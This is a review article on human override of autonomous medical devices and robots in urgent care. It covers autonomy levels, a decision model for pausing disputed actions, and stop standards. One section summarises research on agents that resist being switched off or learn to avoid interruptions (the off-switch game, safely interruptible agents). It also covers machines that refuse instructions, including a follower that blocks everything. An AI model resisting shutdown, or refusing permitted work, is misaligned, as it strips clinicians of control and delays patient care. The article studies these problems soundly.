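# Human override of autonomous agents in emergency medicine and robotics

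## What it means to override an autonomous agent in urgent care

In medicine, an autonomous agent is a device, robot or program that chooses and carries out actions on a patient without a person approving each one. An override is any human act that prevents, stops, changes or replaces one of those actions. One way to handle a disputed action is for the system to suspend it, record the reasons on both sides, and notify a person responsible for the patient. In routine care this can often take an hour without harm, but in urgent care the patient may have only minutes, and the interruption can prevent a harmful treatment or delay a necessary one.

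Suppose a patient is bleeding during an abdominal operation. A closed-loop controller (a device that measures a patient variable and adjusts treatment in response) uses the pressure wave from a catheter in an artery to estimate how much blood the heart pumps with each beat, and how much that amount varies as the ventilator fills and empties the lungs. Wide variation usually means that more fluid would help, so the controller is about to give a 100 mL bolus (a single measured dose). The anaesthetist sees on the monitor that the heart rhythm has become irregular. Irregular beats pump varying amounts of blood whatever the patient's fluid level, so the reading is probably false.

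The patient is hypothetical, but the controller is real, and its design determines what the anaesthetist can do. In *A Pilot Study Assessing a Closed-Loop System for Goal-Directed Fluid Therapy* (Gricourt, Prin Derre and colleagues, 2022), which covered planned operations, a senior anaesthetist had to approve each bolus before it was given. Strictly speaking, a controller that needs approval before each action is not an autonomous agent.

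Rinehart, Lilot and colleagues (2015), in *Closed-loop assisted versus manual goal-directed fluid therapy during high-risk abdominal surgery*, let a similar controller start boluses by itself, with a sound and a visual signal to alert the anaesthetist each time. Here a person who disagrees has to intervene, and can do so in several ways:

- A **hold** suspends the planned bolus until a person decides. Somebody must also choose the timeout default, which is what the system does if nobody answers in time. If the default is to give the fluid, a busy anaesthetist's patient gets a bolus on a false reading. If the default is to withhold it, a patient with a true reading goes without.
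- A **stop** ends a bolus that is already running. The controller delivers 100 mL over six minutes, so a stop at three minutes leaves about 50 mL in the patient.
- A **takeover** transfers direct control to the person. Rinehart and colleagues' anaesthetists could put the controller on standby, where it only monitored, and give fluid by hand.

A clinician might need to take over when a patient is bleeding heavily, even if every reading is correct, because the controller's top rate is 1,000 mL an hour and Rinehart and colleagues did not design it for high-volume resuscitation. They also required the anaesthetist to authorise fluid in amounts of no more than 500 mL, enough for five boluses or half an hour at the top rate. This is a kind of approval, but for a quantity of fluid rather than a particular bolus.

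An audit log is a time-stamped record of observations, proposals, decisions and actions, kept for later review. In the bleeding patient's case, it would include the pressure wave, the proposed bolus, the anaesthetist's refusal and the reason for it. If the agent is an AI model, the log may also include a reasoning trace, the text in which the model sets out steps towards its decision. The trace may not reflect what produced the decision. Escalation means passing a decision or warning to another person, usually someone more senior.

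### Three kinds of dispute

The case of the anaesthetist and the fluid controller is the most familiar kind of dispute, in which a person objects to a machine's action. The machine will continue unless somebody intervenes, so the main danger is that nobody notices the error in time.

Sometimes the machine rejects a person's instruction. The University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction*, a practical guide for designers of healthcare AI, describes an imagined insulin pump in intensive care that requires an electronic medication order. A nurse has only a doctor's spoken order, because the patient needs insulin before the doctor can do the paperwork. The pump lets the nurse override it manually, then sends the doctor reminders to complete the order. A rescuer using a public-access defibrillator, however, cannot make it deliver a shock unless it detects a rhythm that a shock could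 treat.

In the remaining kind, a computer blocks a person's order while giving no treatment of its own. Hospital ordering software does this when a doctor prescribes a drug that interacts badly with another. Clinicians can dismiss many of these warnings with a click, but they cannot clear a hard stop alone and must take a further step, such as calling a pharmacist.

Evidence about one of these disputes applies only partly to another. A study of doctors clicking through drug warnings measures how people respond when a computer interrupts them. It shows little about whether an anaesthetist would spot a bad bolus, because the anaesthetist has to interrupt the machine. Doing nothing also has opposite results, since the patient goes untreated if nobody answers a hard stop but receives the full bolus if nobody notices it. Findings about the record and the message apply better across disputes.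 If clinicians under pressure type "other" as their reason for dismissing a drug warning, they may well do the same when they refuse a bolus.

### Machines in use and the authority they have

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, proposes five levels of clinical autonomy. At A0 the system gives information, and at A1 it gives advice. At A2 it prepares an action that it can execute only after a person gives explicit, informed authorisation for that case. At A3 it acts within set bounds without anyone authorising the individual case at the time. A4 is adaptive autonomous management. The level applies to a particular task and action in a particular workflow, so one device can have different levels in different hospitals or modes.

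Liu and Liu wrote the scale for decision-support software, so applying it to pumps and robots takes some judgement. The levels in the table are inferences from how each machine works.

| Machine | What it does without a person approving that action | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid controller with a check on every bolus | Calculates and proposes a bolus | A2 |
| Fluid or blood-pressure controller running by itself | Gives doses towards a target that the anaesthetist chose | A3 |
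| Closed-loop ventilator | Adjusts breaths within the clinician's limits | A3 |
| Semi-automatic defibrillator | Analyses the rhythm and charges; the rescuer presses the button | A2 |
| Fully automatic defibrillator | Delivers the shock after a warning | A3 |
| Surgical or catheter robot under direct control | Nothing; it follows the operator's movements | Off the scale |
| Bone-milling robot | Cuts to a plan that the surgeon has reviewed | A2 |
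| Software agent that drafts orders | Prepares the order for a clinician to release | A2 |
| Software agent that places orders under a protocol | Places the order | A3 |

The most independent machines in urgent care are therefore rather narrow. A defibrillator makes one decision from one signal. Closed-loop infusion is broader but less established. *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Planning and Management of Liver Resection* cites a scoping review that found ten distinct closed-loop fluid systems at different stages of development. A3 fits Rinehart and colleagues' controller better than A4 because the anaesthetist chooses the target and caps the volume, though the controller also corrects its predictions after each bolus, which might suggest A4.

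Most surgical robots have little autonomy. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) identified 49 surgical robots among devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. They judged that 42 of these (86%) worked under the surgeon's continuous control. Only three could generate a plan for the individual patient, and those three mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles, none of which is emergency work. In 2026, *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* still placed clinical robots mostly at the lower levels of autonomy. The FDA scheduled a workshop for 2 and 3 December 2026, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities*, on how to weigh the benefits and risks of these devices.

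Catheter robots matter more for emergencies, because they could bring stroke treatment to hospitals that lack a specialist. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ones in clinical use are mostly remote-controlled versions of ordinary catheters, and that robots for removing clots from the brain are at an earlier stage than those for the heart. *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory system with several control modes. In one mode (A1), an AI agent only displays the movement it recommends. In another, the agent steers while the operator holds down a red button, and letting go both stops the agent and returns control to the operator. In a further mode (A3), the agent steers from start to finish.

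Software agents have been given the most autonomy outside urgent care. Utah has let an AI system renew prescriptions, and Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the state's draft law of 24 November 2026. The draft distinguishes assistive systems, which need a clinician's decision before any clinical action, from directive systems, which act first under an approved written protocol, and autonomous systems, which diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. A review is meaningful only if it covers the specific output for the specific patient before that output reaches the patient. This is close to the authorisation that Liu and Liu require at A2, and under either definition a clinician who approves forty orders with one click has not reviewed them.

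More cautious designs limit the agent to preparing work. In *From digital servitude to AI residents*, Zhai (2026) proposes an agent that assembles low-risk work for a clinician to check, with deliberate friction at high-risk steps. There is little evidence from the ward for agents of any kind. A review of the field by Ardic (2026) found mostly technical validation, prototypes and conceptual frameworks.

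A single autonomy level can also hide differences between systems. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review of clinical robots, recommends reporting separately what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work proceeds without human input, and who approves, overrides and remains accountable. For example, two A3 pumps may be equally independent while one has a nurse at the bedside and the other has a nurse covering twelve beds.

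### Why an emergency is different

In an emergency, waiting is itself an action and does harm, whereas pausing a program that is about to delete a file does almost none. Fischer and colleagues give the example of a stroke in which a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. Nerve cells die while the blockage lasts, and the success of treatment depends critically on the time from first symptoms to restored blood flow. Spending two minutes on a disputed catheter movement allows two more minutes of damage, even if the objection was right.

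Turning a treatment off may also be more dangerous than leaving it on. Norepinephrine, a drug that narrows blood vessels, maintains blood pressure in many very sick patients. The body clears it within minutes, so stopping the pump can make blood pressure collapse. The danger is even clearer with a ventilator. Clinicians rarely want to just stop machines like these. The override has to let them take control, or the device needs a fallback mode (the state it enters when it detects a fault and stops automatic control) that keeps some treatment going.

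In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, a separate viewpoint on machines that act physically, Liu and Liu (2026) propose limiting a machine's authority by how recoverable its credible failures are. This depends on whether people can detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse it or compensate for it, and on whether its consequences are bounded. The disputed bolus does fairly well on these criteria because it takes six minutes and 100 mL is a small amount for most adults. A defibrillator's shock is over in milliseconds, too fast to interrupt, so any useful check has to come before it. A ventilator is easy to interrupt, but interrupting it is itself a hazard. The framework is conceptual, and Liu and Liu acknowledge that it still needs empirical validation.

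Time pressure is used to justify both human control and automation. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* lists time-critical consequences among the reasons for keeping a task in a physician's hands, and *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* puts direct and time-critical actions in a top risk tier of their own. Yet automatic defibrillators exist because a trained person often cannot arrive in time. These positions can be reconciled because generative AI handles open-ended judgements that are hard to verify quickly, whereas a defibrillator performs a narrow task that engineers can test in advance on recorded heart rhythms. Who should decide depends less on time pressure alone than on whether a person could notice an error and act on it before the harm is done. Liu and Liu likewise argue that human control belongs where intervention can change the outcome.

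### Automation bias and loss of situational awareness

A supervisor must notice a problem before overriding the agent. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, develops when the machine has worked well in the past. In the University of York's example, an insulin pump has successfully managed patients with sepsis, but its software fails to detect that the current patient needs tighter blood sugar control than usual. A clinician who has come to trust the pump may miss this too.

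Loss of situational awareness differs from automation bias in that the person no longer knows the state of the patient and the machine well enough to judge what is happening or predict what comes next. An anaesthetist who approves a twelfth bolus without looking at the waveform, because the first eleven were fine, shows automation bias. An anaesthetist has lost situational awareness if they return from another task to an alarm and don't know how much fluid the patient has had. The two problems need different designs, because a warning that a reading is doubtful might help the first anaesthetist, but the second needs the recent history before any warning makes sense.

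Automation makes both problems more likely, partly because it frees clinicians to do other things, which is also its appeal. *Automated closed-loop versus manually controlled norepinephrine infusion*, a randomised trial, starts from the observation that adjusting the drug by hand takes considerable time and attention, which clinicians could spend on other duties. But clinicians who turn to those duties are no longer watching the infusion. The University of York guide therefore recommends deciding in advance when the machine should hand over, to whom, with what information and by what means. Its model pump predicts that it will lose control of the blood sugar, sounds an alarm, and gives the nurse its dosing history and forecast. This would help a great deal if the pump can detect when it is reaching its limits, but a pump working from a false reading may have no sign that anything is wrong.

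### Kinds of evidence

Few studies test the hold, the record and the notification together, so most of the evidence concerns one of them or a related system. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, give more weight to prospective, multicentre, randomised and workflow studies than to retrospective work and prototypes. That ranking is sensible for judging whether a system benefits patients, but some questions about overrides need evidence from retrospective work or prototypes.

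Mathematical theory can establish when a pause does more good than harm, but it needs estimates from other sources of who is likely to be right and how fast the patient is getting worse. With simulators and laboratory models, researchers can stage a rare failure many times and watch what supervisors do, but the participants know that nobody's life is at stake. The machine may also behave differently outside the simulation. Fischer and colleagues' agent reached its target in 81% of fully autonomous runs on a computer, but in 23% when it steered a real guidewire through a 3D-printed model of the same arteries.

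Patient trials come closest to showing whether automation, or a clinician's power to refuse it, improves care, but they are usually too small to detect rare disasters. A randomised trial of *Computer assisted Individualized Hemodynamic* management, for instance, had 19 patients in the automated group. Even if none of 19 patients were seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 15%, at 95% confidence. Many devices lack even this much evidence. Lee and colleagues found clinical testing data for only 19 of the 49 surgical robots they examined.

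Records from routine care cover far more patients, and they can show how often clinicians override a system and what reasons they enter. It is harder to tell from them whether an override was correct. If the anaesthetist refuses the bolus and the patient does well, nobody can tell from the log what the bolus would have done. Accident reports can give a minute-by-minute account of an alarm that nobody answered, but they cannot be used to estimate how often alarms are answered, because people rarely file a report when that happens.

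## Theory: when pausing a disputed action is better than letting it run

Whether to pause a disputed action depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how well the person reviewing it can tell, and what the wait costs the patient. Suppose a machine is about to act and somebody objects. Five quantities describe the choice:

- **p** is the chance that the disputed action is wrong.
- **q** is the chance that the person who decides judges it correctly.
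- **H** is the harm if the action is wrong and runs.
- **d** is the harm of delaying a right action.
- **D** is the harm of cancelling a right action.

If the action runs at once, harm follows only when it is wrong, so the expected harm (the average over many such cases) is pH. If the system holds the action, a wrong one still runs whenever the person misjudges it, which costs p(1 − q)H. A right one either goes ahead late or the person mistakenly cancels it, and together these cost (1 − p)[qd + (1 − q)D]. Pausing is better when the two costs add up to less than pH, which simplifies to:

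pqH > (1 − p)[qd + (1 − q)D]

The left side is the harm the pause prevents, and the right side is the harm it causes. With illustrative values of p = 0.1, q = 0.9, H = 100 and D = 50, the left side is 9. If delay does little harm, say d = 2, the right side is 6.12 and the system should pause. If d = 10, the right side is 12.6 and the action should run. The two sides are equal when d is about 5.6, so the same objection to the same bolus might justify pausing for a stable patient but not for one who is getting worse quickly.

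The condition assumes that delay does no harm when the action is wrong. That is reasonable if the patient needs no treatment, but a patient who is about to get the wrong treatment may urgently need a different one. If the wait adds a harm e in these cases, the left side of the condition becomes p(qH − e). With d = 2, pausing is still better until e reaches about 29.

The result is more sensitive to q. With d = 2, pausing becomes the worse choice if q falls from 0.90 to below about 0.85, and the holds themselves can lower q. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), which concerns software agents, warns that people review less well when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a conceptual formula for how many actions to review, which weighs the cost of each review against the expected harm of an unreviewed action and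 allows for errors that build on earlier ones. In its worked example, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions when the harm is a third of the review cost, and every action when the harm exceeds the review cost. But the formula has no term for tired reviewers, so following it would probably lead to too much review where one clinician has to answer every request.

### How long to wait, and what to do if nobody answers

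A longer hold gives the person more time to get the decision right, which raises q, but it also raises d. The table compares three holds with no hold, keeping the other illustrative numbers the same.

| Hold | q | d | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10.0 |
| Short | 0.80 | 1 | 11.7 |
| Medium | 0.90 | 2 | 7.1 |
| Long | 0.95 | 10 | 11.3 |

Here the short hold is worse than none, because the person has too little time to judge well and cancels too many right actions.

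The default for when nobody answers before the timeout needs a separate calculation. Running the action late causes an expected harm of pH + (1 − p)d, and cancelling it causes an expected harm of (1 − p)D. With p = 0.1 and d = 2, these are 11.8 and 45, so the unanswered action should go ahead, even though it was worth pausing. Cancelling is the better default only if p is above about 0.32, or if a missed treatment does much less harm. With D = 5, for instance, the expected harm from cancelling would be only 4.5.

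A bad default for unanswered actions can make a hold harmful. Suppose the wait is equally long whether or not somebody answers. If unanswered actions run, the medium hold is worth having as long as somebody answers at least 38% of the time, but if the system cancels them, that threshold rises to about 92%.

### Why an objection changes the estimate of p

p should be the machine's error rate among disputed actions, not its overall error rate. Suppose a fluid controller is wrong in 2% of its boluses, and the anaesthetist objects to 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 boluses, 20 are wrong and draw 12 objections, while 980 are right and draw 49. So 12 of the 61 disputed boluses are wrong, and p is about 20%. If the anaesthetist objected at random, p would still be 2%. Under the condition with d = 2, letting the bolus run is better if p is 2%, but pausing is clearly better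 if p is 20%.

The value of q should likewise reflect disputed cases, which are probably harder than average. The expected harm also depends on who decides. If the objector decides and never reconsiders, the hold is a veto, with an expected harm of (1 − p)D. In this example, the expected harm is about 40 for the veto, about 20 for letting the bolus run, and about 7 for a hold with a fresh judgement that is right 90% of the time. A veto would do much better if missing a bolus did little harm.

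The same logic applies when the machine raises the doubt. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that proposes to lift an item from a high shelf. The operator puts the chance of danger at 30%. A safe lift is worth 430 and a dangerous one −840, so the lift looks slightly worthwhile (+49 on average). But the robot's sensors have detected a collapsing bracket. If the operator knows that the robot asks for approval only when it detects a hazard, she can infer from the request that she should stop the lift. If she treats requests as routine, she will approve this one too. The robot then has no reason to accept the penalty for asking, and the dangerous lift goes ahead. Tong suggests making requests credible, or rare enough to be informative.

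Tong's operator can intervene only when the robot requests it, a rule that also appears in *The Oversight Game* (2025). An anaesthetist with a stop button is in a better position because she can intervene without a request, provided she notices the problem.

### The off-switch game

AI safety researchers have studied whether a machine that pursues a goal would have a reason to let people stop it. An agent that is certain of its goal may have a reason to resist, because it cannot achieve anything once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how uncertainty about the goal can remove this reason.

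"The Off-Switch Game" models a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off, which has a value of 0. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. A human who knows what they want will allow the action only if it is good, so waiting is worth 6. The human's choice gives the robot useful information, and if waiting itself does no harm, that information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Even at 99% confidence, the robot gains a little by waiting (9.9 against 9.8).

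This changes if the human makes mistakes. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, waiting is better only if the human's chance of being right is higher than the robot's confidence in the action. A robot that is 60% confident should defer to a human who is right 70% of the time, but a robot that is 95% confident should not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a more general formula for a human who errs mostly when little is at stake:

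Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

Δ is the robot's gain from waiting over its next best option. μ and σ² are the mean and variance of its estimate of the action's value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules its best guess. E[π′] measures how closely the human's decisions follow the action's true value. So the robot has more reason to wait when it is unsure of that value and the human judges it well. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Designers also cannot rely on making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of robot beliefs and human error.

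In emergencies, the most doubtful assumption is that asking the human has no downside. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* lists this as one of three assumptions the result depends on, along with a rational human and a game that happens only once. In the 60% example, waiting gains the robot 4, so it should act at once if the delay harms the patient by more than 4. This harm is d again, now as a factor in the robot's decision.

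The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, a human wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system is running, while the AI assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. Running old code on the new system does little damage, but running new code on the old system crashes the computer. The average payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks first, and 1.75 if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code.

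The anaesthetist and the fluid controller also have different information, since one sees the heart rhythm and the other has the pressure calculations. Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely decide alone. Partial communication never lowers the payoff, but the machine can end up deferring less often under the best policy. The payoff result is a reason to show the anaesthetist the controller's inputs at the moment of the hold, though there may not be time to read them.

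Some researchers would rather not rely on the agent's uncertainty at all. *New paper*, a note from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises a reply by Carey, who argues for a shutdown mechanism that relies on fewer assumptions, such as one small verified module working correctly. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks deference and access to the off switch strictly above the agent's task. This ranking makes the agent easier to control, but in an emergency it could keep a patient waiting for a decision however much harm the delay caused.

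### How interruptions distort learning

If a machine keeps learning while in use, interruptions can affect what it learns. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong consider a robot that learns from numerical rewards. It gets 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it gets nothing. Working outside therefore earns an average of 0.5, which gives the robot more incentive to stay inside, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out. A drug controller that learned this way might start to underdose the patients whose doses clinicians most often stop.

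The proposed remedy treats the interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour and keeps it out of what the agent learns about the task. Q-learning, a standard method, already does this because after each step it updates its estimates as if the agent will take the best available action next, whatever it actually does. A related method called Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if an interruption forces it, so the agent learns to rate situations poorly if people tend to interrupt there. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by updating Sarsa with an action drawn from the agent's own policy.

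Their guarantee is that the bias eventually disappears if the agent keeps exploring and interruptions are not too frequent at first, which does not protect the first few hundred patients. It also does not cover every method. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that policy-gradient methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly, are not safely interruptible as they stand, though a simple modification sometimes fixes them. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) addresses the harder case of several agents learning together.

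Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to learn nothing from being interrupted, because they assume that its reward is already correct. This conflicts with the off-switch game, in which the robot should treat being switched off as evidence that its action was bad. Learning nothing may be appropriate when a clinician stops a pump to move the patient, but not when the clinician stops it because the dose is wrong, since the designers need to know about that error. A log of the reason for each stop would let them separate the two cases before they retrain the device.

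### Machines that object to instructions

A machine can also object to a human's instruction. Researchers call this intelligent disobedience when it prevents harm, and the usual model is a guide dog that refuses to step into traffic. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) sets out five steps for a machine. It holds a standing goal such as the person's safety, interprets the immediate instruction, and guesses the plan behind it. It then checks whether the plan conflicts with its goals, and if so it proposes an alternative, asks for clarification or overrides the instruction. One of the paper's examples is a surgical robot that pauses a surgeon's suturing when it detects unexpected bleeding.

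The case for letting a machine object is that people make mistakes and machines sometimes have information that people lack. An objection can be useful even if it isn't final. Briggs and Scheutz (2017), in Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, describe a small robot that refused to walk off the edge of a table until a person promised to catch it. In another of their experiments, people told a robot to knock down a tower of cans it had just built. When the robot obeyed at once, everyone gave the order. When it protested and made sobbing noises, 12 of 23 people left the tower standing. Protests can therefore change what people do, but this one contained no information about danger, and a clinician might give way to a mistaken machine just as easily.

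Mirsky also gives reasons for caution. If a machine can disobey, it becomes harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong, and people may lose trust in a machine that contradicts them, even if it was right. Someone could also exploit the ability to disobey to bypass the machine's own safeguards. Surgery is a particularly difficult setting because its goals are complex, its rules are often unclear and feedback comes late.

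A machine responsible only for preventing harm may also block everything. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a leader who proposes actions and a follower who can refuse them. The follower is rewarded for blocking harmful actions but not for reaching the leader's goal, so it would prefer a "safety trap", in which it blocks harmful proposals forever and the goal is never reached. The paper shows that the players still reach the goal under optimal play if a safe route exists. But in the model, the follower always knows which actions are harmful, and nothing changes while the two disagree. In an emergency, the patient deteriorates during every refusal, so a safe route that exists at the start may be gone a few minutes later.

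Most proposals therefore give the person a way to insist. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell et al., 2026) argues that a machine should give reasons for every refusal, and that a person who overrides it should have the authority to do so and accept liability. Users could overrule refusals that protect themselves, but not refusals that protect other people nearby. This distinction is hard to apply in medicine, where the surgeon gives the instruction and the patient bears the risk. If the patient counts as another person nearby, the surgeon could never overrule a refusal that protects the patient. Yet one of the paper's examples of a refusal that should be open to challenge is a robot refusing a surgeon's risky but necessary approach.

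The pause condition applies here too, with the person's order as the disputed action. A refusal that nobody can override is a veto, which is better than obeying only when pH > (1 − p)D. A defibrillator can meet this test because it reads heart rhythms much more reliably than an untrained rescuer. A machine seems less likely to meet it when an experienced surgeon is deciding how to control bleeding.

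### When a clinician and an AI system disagree

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) argue that it is often a mistake to assume, as these models do, that one side is right and the task is to find out which. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, a history of bleeding from the gut and chronic kidney disease. A well-tested AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor prefers to monitor the patient closely without treatment, partly because the patient is stable and worried about bleeding.

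Pozzi and colleagues reject three general rules for such cases:

- **Defer to the AI.** This puts too much weight on accuracy, and the doctor has evidence that the system lacks, such as how the patient looks and what they fear.
- **Let the doctor overrule it.** Guidelines rarely specify when this is appropriate, and routine overruling wastes what the system could contribute.
- **Ask another doctor.** This takes time that the patient may not have, and the second doctor may suggest yet another treatment.

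The doctor might instead choose a short course of blood thinners, a compromise that neither side proposed at first. Disagreement can be useful because it shows that the evidence is uncertain or that the two sides are weighing different risks. Pozzi and colleagues add that both sides can agree and still be wrong. A hold triggered only by an objection would therefore miss any error that the clinician and the machine share.

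They conclude that no standard protocol should settle every kind of disagreement. This is a persuasive argument against deciding in advance who wins, but a weaker one against deciding in advance who must answer, how long they have and what happens if they don't. Clinicians have little time to settle these rules during an emergency, and a protocol can set them beforehand while leaving the treatment decision open.

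### What the models leave out

In the off-switch game, switching the robot off has a value of 0, which cannot be right for a ventilator or a norepinephrine pump. For such machines, the disputed action should be compared with what the device does during the hold, such as continuing at the previous rate. A good fallback mode lowers d and may make a hold worthwhile when a complete stop would not be.

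The pause condition also assumes that the action runs either in full or not at all. An anaesthetist could give half the bolus and watch the response, which would limit the harm if the reading is false and help show whether it is. The patient's condition can also change during the hold, so a bolus that was right when the controller proposed it may be wrong two minutes later. The system should therefore check the readings again before it releases a held action.

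Harm to other patients is also missing from both d and D. A nurse covering twelve beds is not watching the other eleven patients while answering one pump's request.

Finally, p and q are hard to estimate because records of refusals seldom show which refusals were right. A difference as small as that between q = 0.90 and q = 0.84 can change the choice, so the condition is more useful for showing designers which quantities to try to improve than for deciding an individual case at the bedside.

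## Device and robot standards: how a machine stops and hands over control

How much a pause harms a patient depends largely on what the machine does during the pause. Engineers decide this when they design the machine, usually working from technical standards and regulators' guidance. Testing a machine against these documents can show that its stop button cuts the power to a motor, but not that a clinician will notice an error and press the button in time, or that the patient will be better off afterwards.

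### Three ways to stop a robot

Robot standards draw on rules for factory machinery, where stopping is usually safe. IEC 60204-1, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines three categories of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a manufacturer's guide to its robot arms, summarises them:

- **Category 0** removes the power immediately.
- **Category 1** brings the robot to an orderly stop and then removes the power.
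- **Category 2** brings the robot to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

The stop category affects where the arm ends up. In a category 0 stop, every joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, whereas in a category 1 stop it stays on the path until it is still. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, the company's arms make a category 0 stop if they exceed a safety limit or if the safety-related part of the control system has a fault. This makes sense for a fault, because a faulty control system may not be able to keep the arm on its path as it stops.

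A separate standard, ISO 13850, sets the functional requirements and design principles for emergency stops. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, says the choice of stop category depends on a risk assessment and on how the machine has to function. According to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the manufacturer wenglor, categories 0 and 1 may be used to shut a machine down when there is danger, but category 2 may not, presumably because a machine that still has power could start moving again.

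According to Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, the emergency stop is a backup to the main protection and must be dependable and available wherever somebody might need it. In robotic surgery, that probably means one button at the surgeon's console and another at the operating table, since the people in those two places see different things.

### Stopping an instrument inside a patient

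Suppose one arm of a surgical robot is holding a torn artery closed, and the surgeon sees another arm drifting towards the bowel. Cutting the power would stop the drift, but the instruments might shift slightly as the joints brake. If the gripper needs power to keep its jaws shut, it will also release the artery. If the jaws lock without power, the artery stays closed, but the team can't withdraw the instrument until somebody opens them by hand. A category 2 stop would avoid these problems, but wenglor rules it out in the event of danger.

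The safety standard for robotic surgical equipment, IEC 80601-2-77 (*Medical electrical equipment*, 2019), defines a gentler kind of stop called a "protective stop", which halts motion to control a risk but leaves the robot's computer able to help resume the operation. A person or the software can trigger it. Designers can also link it to the instruments' energy supply so that it turns off a cutting current. The definition doesn't specify a stop category, but category 2 seems the closest. In the example, both arms would stop moving with the gripper still closed, and the surgeon could then decide what to do.

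Even a good stop takes time, and the standard has an annex of equations for stopping performance and minimum distances. For example, an instrument moving at 20 mm per second travels 2 mm if the robot takes a tenth of a second to respond, and another 1 mm if it then slows steadily to a halt over the next tenth. If a person has to see the problem and press a button, which might take half a second, that adds 10 mm. A manual stop is therefore weak protection against a sudden slip near a blood vessel, so most of the protection has to come from limits on speed, force and position.

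The surgeon may take over by controlling the robot directly, as the operator of the catheter system does by letting go of the red button, or the team may remove the robot and finish by hand. To remove it, they have to open the instrument's jaws, straighten the instrument, draw it out and move the arms away from the table. The robot may be unable to help with any of this if it has no power. A sensible order would be to make a protective stop, withdraw under power if the controls still work, and cut the power only if they don't.

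The IEC also requires that the robot pose no unacceptable risk if its motion control degrades or the surgeon loses information essential to the operation. Losing information matters for takeover because a surgeon who has lost the camera image can't safely steer the instruments.

The standard is less helpful on how much control the surgeon should have. Its drafting group avoided the word "robot", partly because regulators felt it implied the machine was performing the operation. They agreed that the equipment only assists and that the surgeon keeps "some level of control or supervision". *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* (Chinzei, 2019) explains that the term chosen instead, "robotically assisted surgical equipment", covers a wide variety of mechanisms, control algorithms and procedures. "Some level" could mean guiding every movement or watching a robot mill bone.

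IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2023), the amended edition of the standard, keeps the annexes on stopping. A draft second edition, listed in ISO's *Medical electrical equipment*, will replace the 2019 text. BSI published the British version of the draft, *BS EN IEC 80601-2-77 Medical electrical equipment* (2026), on 5 June.

### How a closed-loop controller starts, stops and falls back

Stopping may be the most dangerous option for a controller giving a drug or oxygen. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) advises manufacturers who want to sell such devices in the United States. The guidance isn't binding, and manufacturers can take another approach that satisfies the law. The FDA refers to IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for these controllers, for much of the detail and recommends that manufacturers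 follow it or an equivalent method.

Automatic control should begin only when the device has enough information about the patient. The FDA calls this information the entrance criteria. For the fluid controller, they might include the patient's weight and a regular heart rhythm. A controller that rechecked the rhythm before every bolus could have caught the false reading in the bleeding patient before the anaesthetist had to object. The exit criteria are the information the device provides when automatic control ends, such as the patient's condition, the device's state and how much treatment it has given.

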